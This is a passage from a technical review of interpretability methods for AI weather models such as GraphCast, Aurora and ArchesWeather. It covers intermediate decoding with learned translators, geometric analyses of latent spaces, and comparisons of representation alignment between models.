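A model's own decoder produces every variable that the model forecasts, not only the quantities a researcher has chosen to probe for. In a method they call intermediate decoding, Beylich and colleagues took the latent states between the processor blocks of GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather and passed them to each model's decoder, which gave a complete weather map for each depth. The maps suggest how a forecast develops from block to block. However, the method needs an extra trained component between the latent state and the decoder, and it is hard to tell how much of each map comes from that component.

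### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The idea comes from research on language models, which predict the next word of a text. The last step of such a model converts the final latent vector into a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. In 2020, a pseudonymous blogger applied this step to vectors from the middle of the language model GPT-2, a method called the logit lens, and got predictions that gradually approached the model's final prediction.

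Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens often fails on models other than GPT-2. On one example passage, it gave no interpretable guesses for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input word.

The residual stream explains why. The final latent state is the state at depth $i$ plus the increments from all later blocks:

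$$\tilde{X}_L = \tilde{X}_i + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(\tilde{X}_j)$$

Passing $\tilde{X}_i$ straight to the last step amounts to setting the whole sum to zero. This is a problem if the increments do not average to zero. Suppose each of GraphCast's 16 blocks adds about 0.5 to some channel, whatever the weather. The channel is then about 8 higher at the end than at the start, and the decoder was trained on states with that offset, which an early state lacks.

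The basis may also change with depth. A network can represent humidity along one direction after block 3 and another after block 12, as long as the later blocks use the new direction. The decoder would then misread the state after block 3, even if that state contained all the information.

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, inserts a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) before the last step. Each layer has its own map, called a translator. The constant makes up for the average of the missing increments, and the matrix can undo a change of basis. Training the translators to match the model's own final output, rather than the true next word, avoided rewarding them for learning facts about language that the model itself had not learned.

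How much a learned translator helps depends on the model and the data. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a learned linear map raised the accuracy of guesses from a language model's middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. *LatentLens* (2026) found that the tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of the vectors representing parts of an image interpretable than the logit lens did in one pair of models, but did worse in the other three pairs. It was therefore not obvious that translators would work for weather models.

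### Training translators for weather models

For GraphCast, Beylich and colleagues compute the forecast at depth $i$ as

$$\hat{X}_i = \mathrm{dec}(W_i \tilde{X}_i + b_i)$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the model's unchanged decoder, $W_i$ is a 512 × 512 matrix and $b_i$ is a vector of 512 constants. Each translator therefore has 262,656 adjustable numbers. It applies the same map at every mesh node, so it cannot move information from one place to another.

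To get training data, Beylich and colleagues ran each model through the year 2020, which gave about 1,460 forecasts per model. They used four-fifths of these to train the translators and the rest for validation. Training minimized the squared difference between the translated state and the model's final latent state:

$$\min_{W_i,\, b_i}\ \sum \lVert W_i \tilde{X}_i + b_i - \tilde{X}_L \rVert^2$$

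Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) had used the same kind of fit on language models in *Jump to Conclusions*. This fit differs from the tuned lens, whose loss compares final outputs. Squared error in latent space gives the most weight to directions that vary a lot, whether or not the decoder is sensitive to them. If the decoder reads a variable from a direction with little variance, the translator may reproduce that direction badly. A poor early map of the variable therefore doesn't prove the latent state lacks the information.

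The test set consisted of 48 forecasts, four for the 10th of each month in 2020. The translators were trained on most of that year's forecasts, so their training set almost certainly includes most of the test cases. This overlap probably matters little, because the GraphCast translator has only 262,656 parameters, far too few to memorize the about 48 million node vectors in its training data. Testing on forecasts from another year would still have been better, because it would have avoided the overlap.

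GraphCast keeps the same mesh and number of channels throughout, so one translator per state is enough. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, a state from a low-resolution stage has to return to the fine grid before the decoder can use it. For ArchesWeather, this takes four steps:

1. A translator converts the state into the form that the model's own upsampling block expects.
2. The upsampling block restores the fine grid.
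3. The skip connection appends the output of the first stage, as in a normal run.
4. Another translator converts the result into the form that the decoder expects.

Aurora's coarsest states still have to pass through two upsampling blocks and need three translators. Beylich and colleagues also tried translating directly to the final state, but the results were worse because this left out the fine detail in the skip connections.

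This makes the maps from the middle of Aurora harder to interpret. The map for block 20, for example, combines the coarse state after block 20 with the fine-grained output of block 6, so any sharp detail in it may come from block 6.

### Alignment of the translated states

To check whether the translators correct the change of basis, Beylich and colleagues compared covariance matrices. A covariance matrix records how much each channel varies over the year and how closely each pair of channels varies together. The similarity between the matrices for depths $i$ and $j$ is

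$$S_{ij} = \frac{\langle C_i, C_j \rangle_F}{\lVert C_i \rVert_F\, \lVert C_j \rVert_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the matrices' overall size, so identical patterns of variation score 1.

Without translators, similarity in GraphCast falls gradually as the distance between blocks increases. In the other two models, it is low or negligible between most stages. Translators make the states considerably more similar, although ArchesWeather's remain much less aligned than those of the other models. Beylich and colleagues infer that most of the drift is a change of basis rather than a change in the features.

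They caution that this evidence is inconclusive because a few high-variance directions can dominate the measure. A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that one state has two uncorrelated channels with variances of 100 and 1, and that another has lost the weaker channel entirely. Their similarity is still

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2} \times 100} \approx 0.99995$$

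If the weak channel represented a small but dangerous storm, the measure would hardly register its loss.

Training the translators also makes some alignment likely, since it pushes every state toward the same final state. The same concern applies to a result from Tempest and colleagues, whose visualization tool for GraphCast also uses translators. They plotted three channels after processor step 4 and found only very small differences from step 16. A translator fitted to step 16 would tend to produce that resemblance even if the model represented the weather quite differently at step 4.

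### Forecasts that skip the processor

Beylich and colleagues translated the encoder's output and sent it to the decoder, skipping every processor block. They then compared the squared error of the resulting forecast with that of persistence, a forecast that the weather will not change.

| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| What the decoder outputs | change since the last input | complete weather state | change since the last input |
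| Squared error as a share of persistence, most variables | about 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with the full forecast, geopotential at 500 hPa | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the full forecast, 2-meter temperature | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The correlations compare the shortened model's predicted change with the full model's. Geopotential at 500 hPa shows the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere, and forecasters use it to follow large-scale waves. A correlation of 0.82 means the shortened GraphCast accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the full model's predicted change ($0.82^2 \approx 0.67$). For Aurora and ArchesWeather, the share is a little over a third.

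The error percentages can't be used to rank the three models. Weather changes more in a day than in six hours, so persistence is easier to beat over ArchesWeather's one-day step. Aurora's decoder also has a harder task because it must reproduce the present weather as well as the change. GraphCast and ArchesWeather add their output to the latest input, so even an output of zero would match persistence.

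A model can forecast large-scale waves even before its mesh nodes have exchanged any information. Beylich and colleagues point out that each node can already use the two input times to determine how the local weather is changing, and the surrounding patch of grid points to determine how it varies in space. If pressure is falling at a point and is lower to the west, a trough is probably approaching from there. The predicted wave patterns in their example lie downstream of the changes between the two input times, so the shortened models do more than repeat the most recent change. LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025) shows a similar GraphCast forecast for April 1, 2020, with plausible changes along a wave in the Southern Hemisphere.

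Position and time of day help too. The shortened GraphCast and Aurora both predict the semidiurnal tide, a global pressure wave with a 12-hour period. A model that repeated the last six hours of change would get the sign of this tide wrong, because the wave reverses every six hours. ArchesWeather forecasts in 24-hour steps, so it doesn't need to predict the tide, which is back where it started after each step.

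ArchesWeather's 24-hour step also complicates the comparison of 2-meter temperatures. Beylich and colleagues suggest that GraphCast does well on this variable because it takes solar radiation as an input, which could explain its advantage over Aurora. But in ArchesWeather, most of the daily cycle cancels out over 24 hours, leaving the harder part of the temperature forecast.

Persistence is also a fairly weak baseline. As with probes, a linear regression on the raw inputs would be a stricter one.

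The error falls with nearly every additional processor block. The only exception in the average loss is the last block of Aurora's first stage, which makes the forecast slightly worse. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, the improvement is largest at the start of each stage and then levels off. Geopotential and sea-level pressure improve early in all three models, while humidity improves most toward the end. The authors interpret this as iterative refinement, in which successive blocks improve the same forecast, rather than a process in which large changes could occur at any depth.

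### The translator's share of the early skill

The forecast without processor blocks depends partly on a translator that learned to predict the processor's final output. But Beylich and colleagues attribute this forecast to the encoder and decoder alone, and conclude that the encoder's output is already a first prediction. Without translators, errors were higher at all depths in all models, and the early maps had unphysically large values.

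If the translator could only rotate and shift the latent state, it would be reasonable to ignore its role. The fit doesn't restrict it in this way. The best possible translator under the squared-error loss is the ordinary linear regression

$$W_i = C_{Li}\, C_i^{-1}, \qquad b_i = \mu_L - W_i \mu_i$$

where $C_{Li}$ is the covariance between the final state and the state at depth $i$, $C_i$ is the covariance of the state at depth $i$, and $\mu_L$ and $\mu_i$ are the two averages. This regression uses anything in the early state that helps to predict the final one.

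Suppose the encoder stores only the pressure change over the past six hours, and the processor computes the next change as about 0.8 times that, plus some detail. The translator would learn the factor of 0.8 from the training data. The decoder would then produce a fairly good forecast from a state that contained no forecast, because the translator had done a simplified version of the processor's work.

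Yom Din and colleagues used linear maps to decode the intermediate states of language models. In the early layers of GPT-2, the top guess after this translation matched the full model's top guess 28–45% of the time. In the first ten layers of BERT, another language model, the match rate was close to zero without a map and 8–52% with one, depending on the layer and how strictly they counted a match. They take this as a sign that the skipped computation is more linear than it had seemed. By the same reasoning, GraphCast's early skill may reflect a processor whose work is partly linear, as well as an encoder that has already made a forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly warns that learned translators can hide intermediate steps because their training makes early guesses look like the final output.

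Restricting $W_i$ to rotations would help distinguish between the explanations, because a rotation can change the basis but cannot rescale some directions relative to others or discard any. If the early forecasts remained good, the case that the encoder's output contains a forecast would be much stronger. Poor forecasts would be less conclusive, since a change of basis can also involve stretching.

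Another approach is to intervene on the model, as Belrose and colleagues did with language models. They found the directions in a model's latent state that most influenced the tuned lens, then removed them from the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. Beylich and colleagues do not run a comparable test, which would show whether the translators rely on the same information as the remaining blocks. Even if they do, the encoder may not have made a forecast, because both could rely on the past pressure change in the example above.

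*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explains that the Jacobian lens, a newer method for language models, uses the model's own derivatives to identify how small changes in an intermediate state would alter the output, rather than fitting a map to the final state. For a weather model, this would show more directly how the remaining blocks use a state. It would still be a linear approximation, and researchers would have to account for effects that spread to neighboring nodes.

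Beylich and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that intermediate decoding cannot recover a model's features if they differ between depths and no affine map connects them. They also note that the method does not link changes in the forecast to the model's learned weights. Their earlier workshop slides list the lack of direct access to interpretable latent features as a limitation. For instance, a decoded map shows a temperature field but not which directions in latent space produced it.

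### From large scales to small

Subtracting consecutive maps shows what each block adds to the forecast. In GraphCast, the early blocks make smooth corrections over large areas, and the late blocks make smaller, more detailed ones. In an example from March 10, 2020, the largest corrections to 500 hPa geopotential over Europe and the North Atlantic shrank from about 300 m²/s² to about 40 m²/s², equivalent to corrections of about 30 meters and 4 meters in the height of the pressure surface. Some features develop over several blocks. In the same example, long, narrow corrections to the wind appeared along fronts south of Greenland and Iceland in the early blocks and grew stronger in later blocks.

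To measure the change in scale, Beylich and colleagues split each correction into waves of different lengths. The total wavenumber $\ell$ is higher for shorter waves, and half a wavelength is roughly $20{,}000/\ell$ kilometers. They then calculated the average wavenumber, weighted by the power $P(\ell)$ of the waves at each scale. This average is the spectral centroid:

$$\text{centroid} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, P(\ell)}{\sum_\ell P(\ell)}$$

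The table gives the centroids for the forecast without processor blocks and for the last block's correction, with the corresponding half-wavelengths in brackets.

| | Geopotential at 500 hPa | West–east wind at 10 meters |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 13 to 71 (1,500 to 280 km) | 50 to 69 (400 to 290 km) |
| Aurora | 27 to 107 (740 to 190 km) | 72 to 357 (280 to 56 km) |
| ArchesWeather | 12 to 25 (1,700 to 800 km) | 18 to 37 (1,100 to 540 km) |

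The progression is smooth in GraphCast, which keeps the same resolution throughout. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, it partly follows the stages, and Aurora returns to larger scales when it enters its coarsest stage. Aurora's corrections also contain tiling patterns at the scale of its patches, so its final value of 357 for wind may not reflect weather alone.

Some of this progression could come from the translators. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, in *On the effective resolution of AI*, show that smoother forecasts get better squared-error scores because they reduce a double penalty. A forecast that puts a sharp front 50 km too far east is wrong both where it predicts the front and where the front really is, while a blurred forecast is only moderately wrong in both places. Training a translator on squared error similarly favors smooth maps. If an early state does not determine the exact position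 of a front, the best linear estimate reduces the uncertain detail. Maps decoded from later states regain that detail, so it looks as though the blocks are adding it.

Research on language models has faced a similar problem. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens and found that more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 33% after the last layer. Frequent tokens also dominate the lens's training loss, so the pattern might have come from the lens. To check, they trained a new lens in which "the" counted only a thousandth as much, and "the" was still one of the most common early guesses. A similar check for weather models would be to retrain the translators with more weight on small scales.

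Some evidence already suggests that the weather result is more than an effect of the translators. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) report that GraphCast and Aurora make large-scale changes in early layers and smaller-scale changes in later ones. They relate this to a hypothesis that latent vectors move like particles toward an energy minimum. In workshop slides with the same title, Craig and colleagues measured scale in the latent space itself and found the progression in three versions of GraphCast. This measurement doesn't require decoding, so it is good support for the general pattern, but it can't confirm the centroids for particular weather variables.

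The reason for this order is less clear. Beylich and colleagues find it intuitive because most atmospheric variation is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the loss fastest. But the loss measures error only in the finished forecast, so a model that added the details first could in principle score just as well. The order may instead follow from the calculation itself, because the position of a front depends on the larger weather system around it.

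### Geostrophic balance

Beylich and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate maps are physically consistent. Air tends to flow from high pressure to low pressure, but the Earth's rotation deflects it, to the right in the Northern Hemisphere and to the left in the Southern. In large weather systems away from the equator, the two effects nearly cancel, and the wind blows along lines of equal pressure instead of across them. This is geostrophic balance. It allows meteorologists to estimate the wind from a map of geopotential $\Phi$:

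$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{geo}} = \frac{1}{f}\, \hat{\mathbf{k}} \times \nabla \Phi, \qquad f = 2\Omega \sin\varphi$$

The gradient $\nabla\Phi$ gives the direction and steepness of the pressure surface's slope, and the cross product with the upward unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{k}}$ turns it by 90 degrees. $\Omega$ is the Earth's rotation rate and $\varphi$ is latitude. The formula fails near the equator, where $f$ approaches zero, so Beylich and colleagues left out latitudes within 20 degrees of the equator.

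The ageostrophic wind is the actual wind minus the geostrophic wind. The ratio of its average strength to that of the geostrophic wind measures imbalance and is 0 in perfect balance. They also calculated the ratio of divergence (air spreading out or coming together) to vorticity (air rotating), which is low in balanced flow. Real air is never perfectly balanced, so the target for each ratio is its value in ERA5. In the complete forecasts, all three models came close to the ERA5 values once the researchers had smoothed ERA5 to each model's effective resolution, using a method from Selz and colleagues.

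For the intermediate maps at 500 hPa, they separated scales above and below a half-wavelength of about 1,000 km. On large scales, both ratios were 0.2 or less from the start, except that ArchesWeather's wind ratio began at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the last stage. On small scales, where balance is naturally weaker, both ratios fell by about 30% during processing. The wind ratio ended near its ERA5 value, and the divergence ratio ended below its ERA5 value.

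The large-scale result is less impressive for GraphCast than it may appear, because GraphCast adds its predicted change to the latest input, which comes from ERA5 and is already balanced. Large-scale flow changes only moderately in six hours, so the sum would remain close to balance even if the predicted change were poor. Aurora is a better test because its decoder has to produce the whole wind and geopotential fields. Even with Aurora, the translator may contribute to the balance, because a regression estimate resembles an average of several states, and the balance equation is linear, so an average of balanced states is also balanced.

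If GraphCast's small-scale wind ratio falls by 30% and ends near the ERA5 value, it must have started about 40% above that value. The first decoded map is then less balanced than the model's input. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from removing small-scale noise that appears only because the researchers skipped the processor. Testing the balance of each predicted change without the input state would show more clearly what the blocks contribute.

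## Geometry of the latent space and similarity between models

Geometric methods use only the latent vectors, whereas linear probes also need labels and intermediate decoding needs translators fitted to the model's final state. Researchers look for the directions along which the vectors vary most, check which vectors lie close together, and compare how two models group the same weather situations. These methods are quick to apply and can reveal patterns that nobody thought to label. But the largest patterns are often just seasonal or geographic, and a person has to work out what each one represents.

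### Principal components and cosine similarity

Principal component analysis (PCA), which Hu and colleagues applied to the air-pollution version of Aurora, starts from the covariance matrix $C$ of the channels and solves

$$C\, w_k = \lambda_k w_k$$

Each component $w_k$ is a direction in latent space, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along it. The first component has the largest variance, and its share of the total is $\lambda_1$ divided by the sum of all the $\lambda_k$. Projecting the vector at each mesh node onto a component gives one number per node, and researchers can plot these numbers on a map.

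Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It depends on the choice of zero point. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. In weather models, the residual stream builds up an offset from block to block, which can make unrelated weather look similar.

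### Troughs and humidity in GraphCast

In April 2026, Tempest and colleagues released an open-source visualization tool that applies both measures to GraphCast. The user chooses a date and draws a circle around a weather feature, such as a low-pressure trough. The tool fits principal components to the mesh nodes inside the circle and maps them over the whole globe. If the first component represents troughs in general, it should also appear at troughs outside the circle. The two case studies use the small GraphCast and a single six-hour step, mostly with the latent state after the last processor block.

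In the first case study, the circle had a radius of 20 degrees and surrounded a trough over the central United States on March 9, 2016. The first component was negative west of the trough and positive east of it. Similar pairs of negative and positive values appeared at other troughs in the Northern Hemisphere, but they were much weaker in the Southern Hemisphere. A day later, the low pressure south of Greenland and the pair there had moved east together. For a North Atlantic trough on June 1, 2017, the pair tilted the opposite way and the pattern elsewhere was less distinct.

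The eastward movement of troughs can explain these pairs, because pressure surfaces fall ahead of a moving trough and rise behind it. GraphCast's decoder outputs the change over six hours, so the last latent state has to contain this pattern. The component may therefore represent the predicted change rather than the concept of a trough.

The second case study used a circle over the Sahel, where moist air from the south meets dry desert air. The first component resembled a map of specific humidity near the surface. Humidity of about 0.015 kg/kg reached Nigeria's northern border in June 2017 but only halfway up the country in December 2016. On each date, the component's strong values covered the same area as this humid air. The component also matched a swirl of moisture in the Atlantic, but the match weakened toward 50 degrees latitude.

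Cosine similarity gave less consistent results. Tempest and colleagues picked a random node in the circle over North America and compared its vector with all the others, but saw no obvious pattern. They found a pattern of mid-latitude waves when they started from a smaller circle in the North Atlantic, but it did not include the North American trough.

Tempest and colleagues judged all of these matches by eye, on two or three dates per case study, and report no correlation coefficients. A 20-degree circle contains only about 310 of the small model's 10,242 nodes, and users can try many circles, dates, variables and components until something looks familiar. Humidity is also closely tied to temperature because warm air can hold more moisture, so the second component might partly track temperature. Tempest and colleagues present the tool as a way to generate hypotheses, and the case studies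 support roughly that use. They also fitted new components for each date. A much stronger test would keep the direction from one date fixed and measure how well it predicts troughs or humidity over a whole year.

### Seasons and storms in Aurora

Kasteleyn and Lucic used PCA to compare the weather at different times over a box around the contiguous United States and nearby waters. They ran the small version of Aurora on ERA5 data from 2005 and took the latent state at the bottleneck, where the processor's resolution is lowest. They described each sample by the mean, standard deviation and root mean square of every channel over the box.

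With about 91 samples per season, the first component accounted for 24.1% of the variance and separated winter from summer, while spring and fall overlapped. The component was very stable. When Kasteleyn and Lucic resampled the data 1,000 times, the resulting first components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original.

Kasteleyn and Lucic then compared 17 storm samples, in which winds reached at least 24 m/s somewhere in the box, to 30 calm samples, in which winds never exceeded 15 m/s. The storms did not form a separate cluster in the first three components. They also projected the samples onto the difference between the storm average and the calm average. The two groups' distributions along this line differed but overlapped. The third component in the storm analysis was unstable, with an average similarity of 0.650 across resamples.

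The seasonal result is unsurprising because Aurora receives the time of year, and temperature and humidity over the United States follow the seasons closely. PCA on the raw ERA5 fields, pooled the same way, would probably also give a seasonal first component. As Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge, the overlap of spring and fall may come from the method, because a single straight axis cannot represent a cycle.

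Kasteleyn and Lucic's results suggest that storms are not among the largest sources of variation in the pooled vectors. Their stronger conclusion, that storms do not form a linearly separable cluster, is based on tests of only a few directions. With 47 samples and far more than 47 numbers in each vector, some flat boundary would almost certainly separate the two groups, even if the labels were random. A probe tested on storms from other years could show whether storms are separable in a useful sense.

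Pooling can also hide a strong local signal. At the 4-degree spacing of the full-size Aurora's middle stages, the box would contain about 100 positions. Suppose that a hurricane raises one channel by 10 at two of these positions, while summer raises it by 1 everywhere:

| | Change at the affected positions | Change in the average over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 10 at 2 positions | 0.2 |
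| Summer | 1 at 100 positions | 1 |

The hurricane's signal is ten times as strong locally, but the season has five times as much effect on the average. The standard deviation preserves more of the storm, which is a good reason to include it. But the box contains mountains, deserts and warm ocean, so the channel may already vary a lot. If its standard deviation is normally 5, the hurricane raises it only to about 5.2, and an ordinary cold front could easily do the same. Pooling also discards the hurricane's location and shape, so the result is compatible with the cyclone features that sparse dictionaries have found at individual nodes in GraphCast.

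### Aurora and the Great Storm of 1987

Kasteleyn and Lucic also traced which inputs contributed to Aurora's latent state during the Great Storm of 1987, which struck England and France. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, an input attribution method. It starts with scores for the latent values in a chosen region and passes them back through the network, one layer at a time:

$$R_i = \sum_k R_k\, \frac{c_{i \to k}}{c_{\text{total} \to k} + \epsilon}$$

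$R_k$ is the score of unit $k$. The contribution $c_{i \to k}$ is the activation of input $i$ multiplied by the weight that connects it to unit $k$, and $c_{\text{total} \to k}$ is the sum of the contributions from all inputs to unit $k$. Each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The constant $\epsilon$, here 0.25, keeps the denominator away from zero.

When Europe was the chosen region, the relevance scores for temperature, wind and pressure were highest around the head of the cyclone and along its fronts. On the comparison date, January 1, 2020, the scores followed fixed geography such as the terrain of Scandinavia. The method also linked surface wind to latent features for the upper troposphere, at around 150 hPa. Kasteleyn and Lucic interpret this link as a sign that Aurora has learned the storm's vertical structure. However, Aurora's encoder combines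 pressure levels, so some relevance would spread between heights even in an untrained copy, and Kasteleyn and Lucic do not report a test with random weights.

To check the scores, they masked the 1% of grid points with the highest relevance in a North Atlantic sector and measured how much the forecast of sea-level pressure changed. The mean squared change was $5.30 \times 10^4$, compared with $1.60 \times 10^4$ after masking a random 1%. The ratio is 3.31, so the typical change was about 1.8 times as large ($\sqrt{3.31} \approx 1.8$). Both changes are measured from Aurora's unmasked forecast, not from the real pressure, so they show how sensitive the forecast was but not how much worse it became.

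The random mask is also a fairly weak control. The high-relevance points cluster around the storm, whereas the random points are scattered across the sector, many of them far from Europe. Masking any compact area near Europe might change the forecast more than masking scattered points. A fairer control would use masks of the same size and shape in calm areas near Europe. One storm is too few to tell how Aurora handles storms in general.

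### Kernel alignment

Researchers cannot compare two models channel by channel, because no channel in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Kernel methods get around this by first comparing weather situations within each model. Let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the first model's vectors for situations $i$ and $j$, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the second model, both after centering. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

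$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

For example, suppose that one small model has two channels and another has only one:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winter storm | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Calm winter day | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Summer day | (−2, 0) | −2 |

The inner products are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

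The products of matching entries add up to 36, and the squared entries add up to 40 for $K$ and 36 for $L$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{36}{\sqrt{40}\,\sqrt{36}} \approx 0.95$$

Model 2 has the same value for the storm and the calm winter day, but the score is still high because the difference between winter and summer dominates both matrices.

A variant called centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA) is more sensitive to local differences. It counts a pair of situations only if the second is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of the first in both models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced the measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in increasingly similar ways, and hypothesized that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

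*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of this convergence is an artifact. Even unrelated sets of vectors get a positive CKA score by chance, and the score grows with the number of channels relative to the number of samples. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling which samples were paired. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. The models still agreed on which data points were neighbors, but not on the distances between them. This result favors nearest-neighbor measures, though *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that a higher score on one measure does not imply that every aspect of the geometry converges.

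### Alignment between GraphCast and Aurora

Craig and colleagues used CKNNA to compare the final latent states of weather models. Their workshop slides, which call the results preliminary, report the following scores for January 2020, calculated at single locations with ten nearest neighbors:

| Comparison | CKNNA |
|---|---|
| Versions of GraphCast | about 0.95 |
| GraphCast and Aurora, tropics | about 0.8 |
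| GraphCast and Aurora, winter mid-latitudes | about 0.5 |

The two example locations are in the Gulf of Guinea and south of Ireland. A single month cannot show whether the alignment changes with the seasons.

For comparison, the slides list scores of 0.03–0.55 for molecular models, with up to 0.85 for similar architectures, and 0.06–0.22 between language and vision models. The weather scores look misleadingly high next to these. The molecular scores come from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used 25 neighbors out of 50,000 samples, or 0.05%. If Craig and colleagues used every six-hourly state in January, they had 124 samples, and ten neighbors are about 8% of those. Two models are more likely to share neighbors when the neighborhood is larger, and Edamadaka and colleagues found that CKNNA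 rises steadily with $k$.

Weather also changes gradually, so the nearest neighbors of a state are often the states a few hours before and after it. Any two models that represent the weather at all would agree on many of these neighbors. In the tropics, where the weather often varies less from day to day, the time of day, which both models receive as an input, may determine many of the other neighbors. This could be one reason for the higher tropical score.

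Shuffling the samples would not correct for this because it also destroys their order in time. A better baseline would match GraphCast's states from January 2020 with Aurora's from January 2019, at the same days of the month and hours. The weather would be different, so any remaining alignment would come from the time of year, the time of day and the gradual change of weather.

### Shared data and shared targets

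Craig and colleagues also correlated the global errors of different models' five-day forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential, and the AI models appeared more similar to one another than to physics-based models. They tentatively conclude that AI weather models share an underlying description of reality. Beylich and colleagues take the behavior they found in GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather as a hint of a universal representation of atmospheric dynamics.

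But the models' forecast errors could correlate for other reasons, even if the models represented the atmosphere quite differently. They were all trained on ERA5, in Aurora's case along with other datasets, and could have picked up the same biases from it. Their training also rewards low average error, which favors smooth forecasts, so they may miss the same small-scale details. If the AI forecasts in the comparison started from the same analysis, they would share its errors too.

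The chemistry results suggest that training data strongly affect how similar models' representations are. Edamadaka and colleagues compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in the training data, models with different architectures but the same training data were more aligned than models with the same architecture but different data. On unfamiliar structures, the models grouped by architecture instead. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent comparison for weather models. It would require models trained on reanalyses from different centers.

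Shared targets are another likely cause. Craig and colleagues compared the models' final latent states, from which the decoders produce forecasts of the same weather six hours ahead. If both forecasts are accurate, the two states must contain much of the same information. Alignment in the middle of the processors would be more informative, although searching all 17 × 49 = 833 pairs of states for the best match would inflate the score, as Gröger and colleagues show. The input also matters, because a representation depends on the data a model receives as well as on the model itself, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Calculating CKNNA between each model and the raw ERA5 fields would show how much of the alignment is already present in the input data.

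*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) provides evidence against a shared description. It tested whether FourCastNet V2, GraphCast, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, another transformer, had learned the physical balances between variables by inserting perfect temperature or wind data into each model. The responses differed widely: on one measure, the benefit ranged from 20.5% for GraphCast to 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, and in another test the insertion had an adverse effect on GraphCast in three of four latitude bands. One would expect more similar responses if the models had all learned the same physics. However, inserting one variable without adjusting the others creates an unusual state. As in chemistry, the models may agree on familiar inputs but differ by architecture on unfamiliar ones.

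### Latent vectors as particles

Craig and colleagues go further and propose what kind of physics the models might be simulating. Their argument has three increasingly speculative steps.

It begins with the residual stream, whose increments resemble the small changes that a numerical model adds at each time step. With very many blocks, the process would approach a differential equation:

$$\frac{dX_n}{ds} = v(X_1, \dots, X_N, s)$$

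$X_n$ is the latent vector at mesh node $n$, and $s$ is depth in the processor, not time in the atmosphere. This step is mostly a change of notation, although 16 blocks only roughly approximate a continuous process.

Craig and colleagues treat each node's vector as the position of a particle in latent space. GraphCast has 40,962 particles moving in 512 dimensions. They all follow the same rule because the nodes share weights, and they influence one another at long range, as in a plasma. In the limit of infinitely many particles, the description reduces to their density $\alpha$. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind for certain toy models. GraphCast fits this description less well because its nodes receive messages only from connected nodes and its edges have their own vectors.

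The last step is the hypothesis that the particles move toward the minimum of a learned free energy:

$$F = \iint W(X, X')\, d\alpha\, d\alpha' + \int V(X)\, d\alpha + \int \alpha \log \alpha$$

$W$ is the energy of interaction between pairs of particles, $V$ is an energy that depends on each particle's own position, and the last term favors spreading out. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) gives the usual definition of such a gradient flow, in which the velocity points down the steepest slope of the energy:

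$$v = -\nabla \frac{\delta F}{\delta \alpha}$$

The fraction is the change in energy from adding a little density at a given position. Craig and colleagues argue that training favors direct paths from the initial to the final state, which would produce this type of flow, but they call the argument "not rigorous" in their slides. They list the meaning of the latent coordinates and the form of the free energy as open questions.

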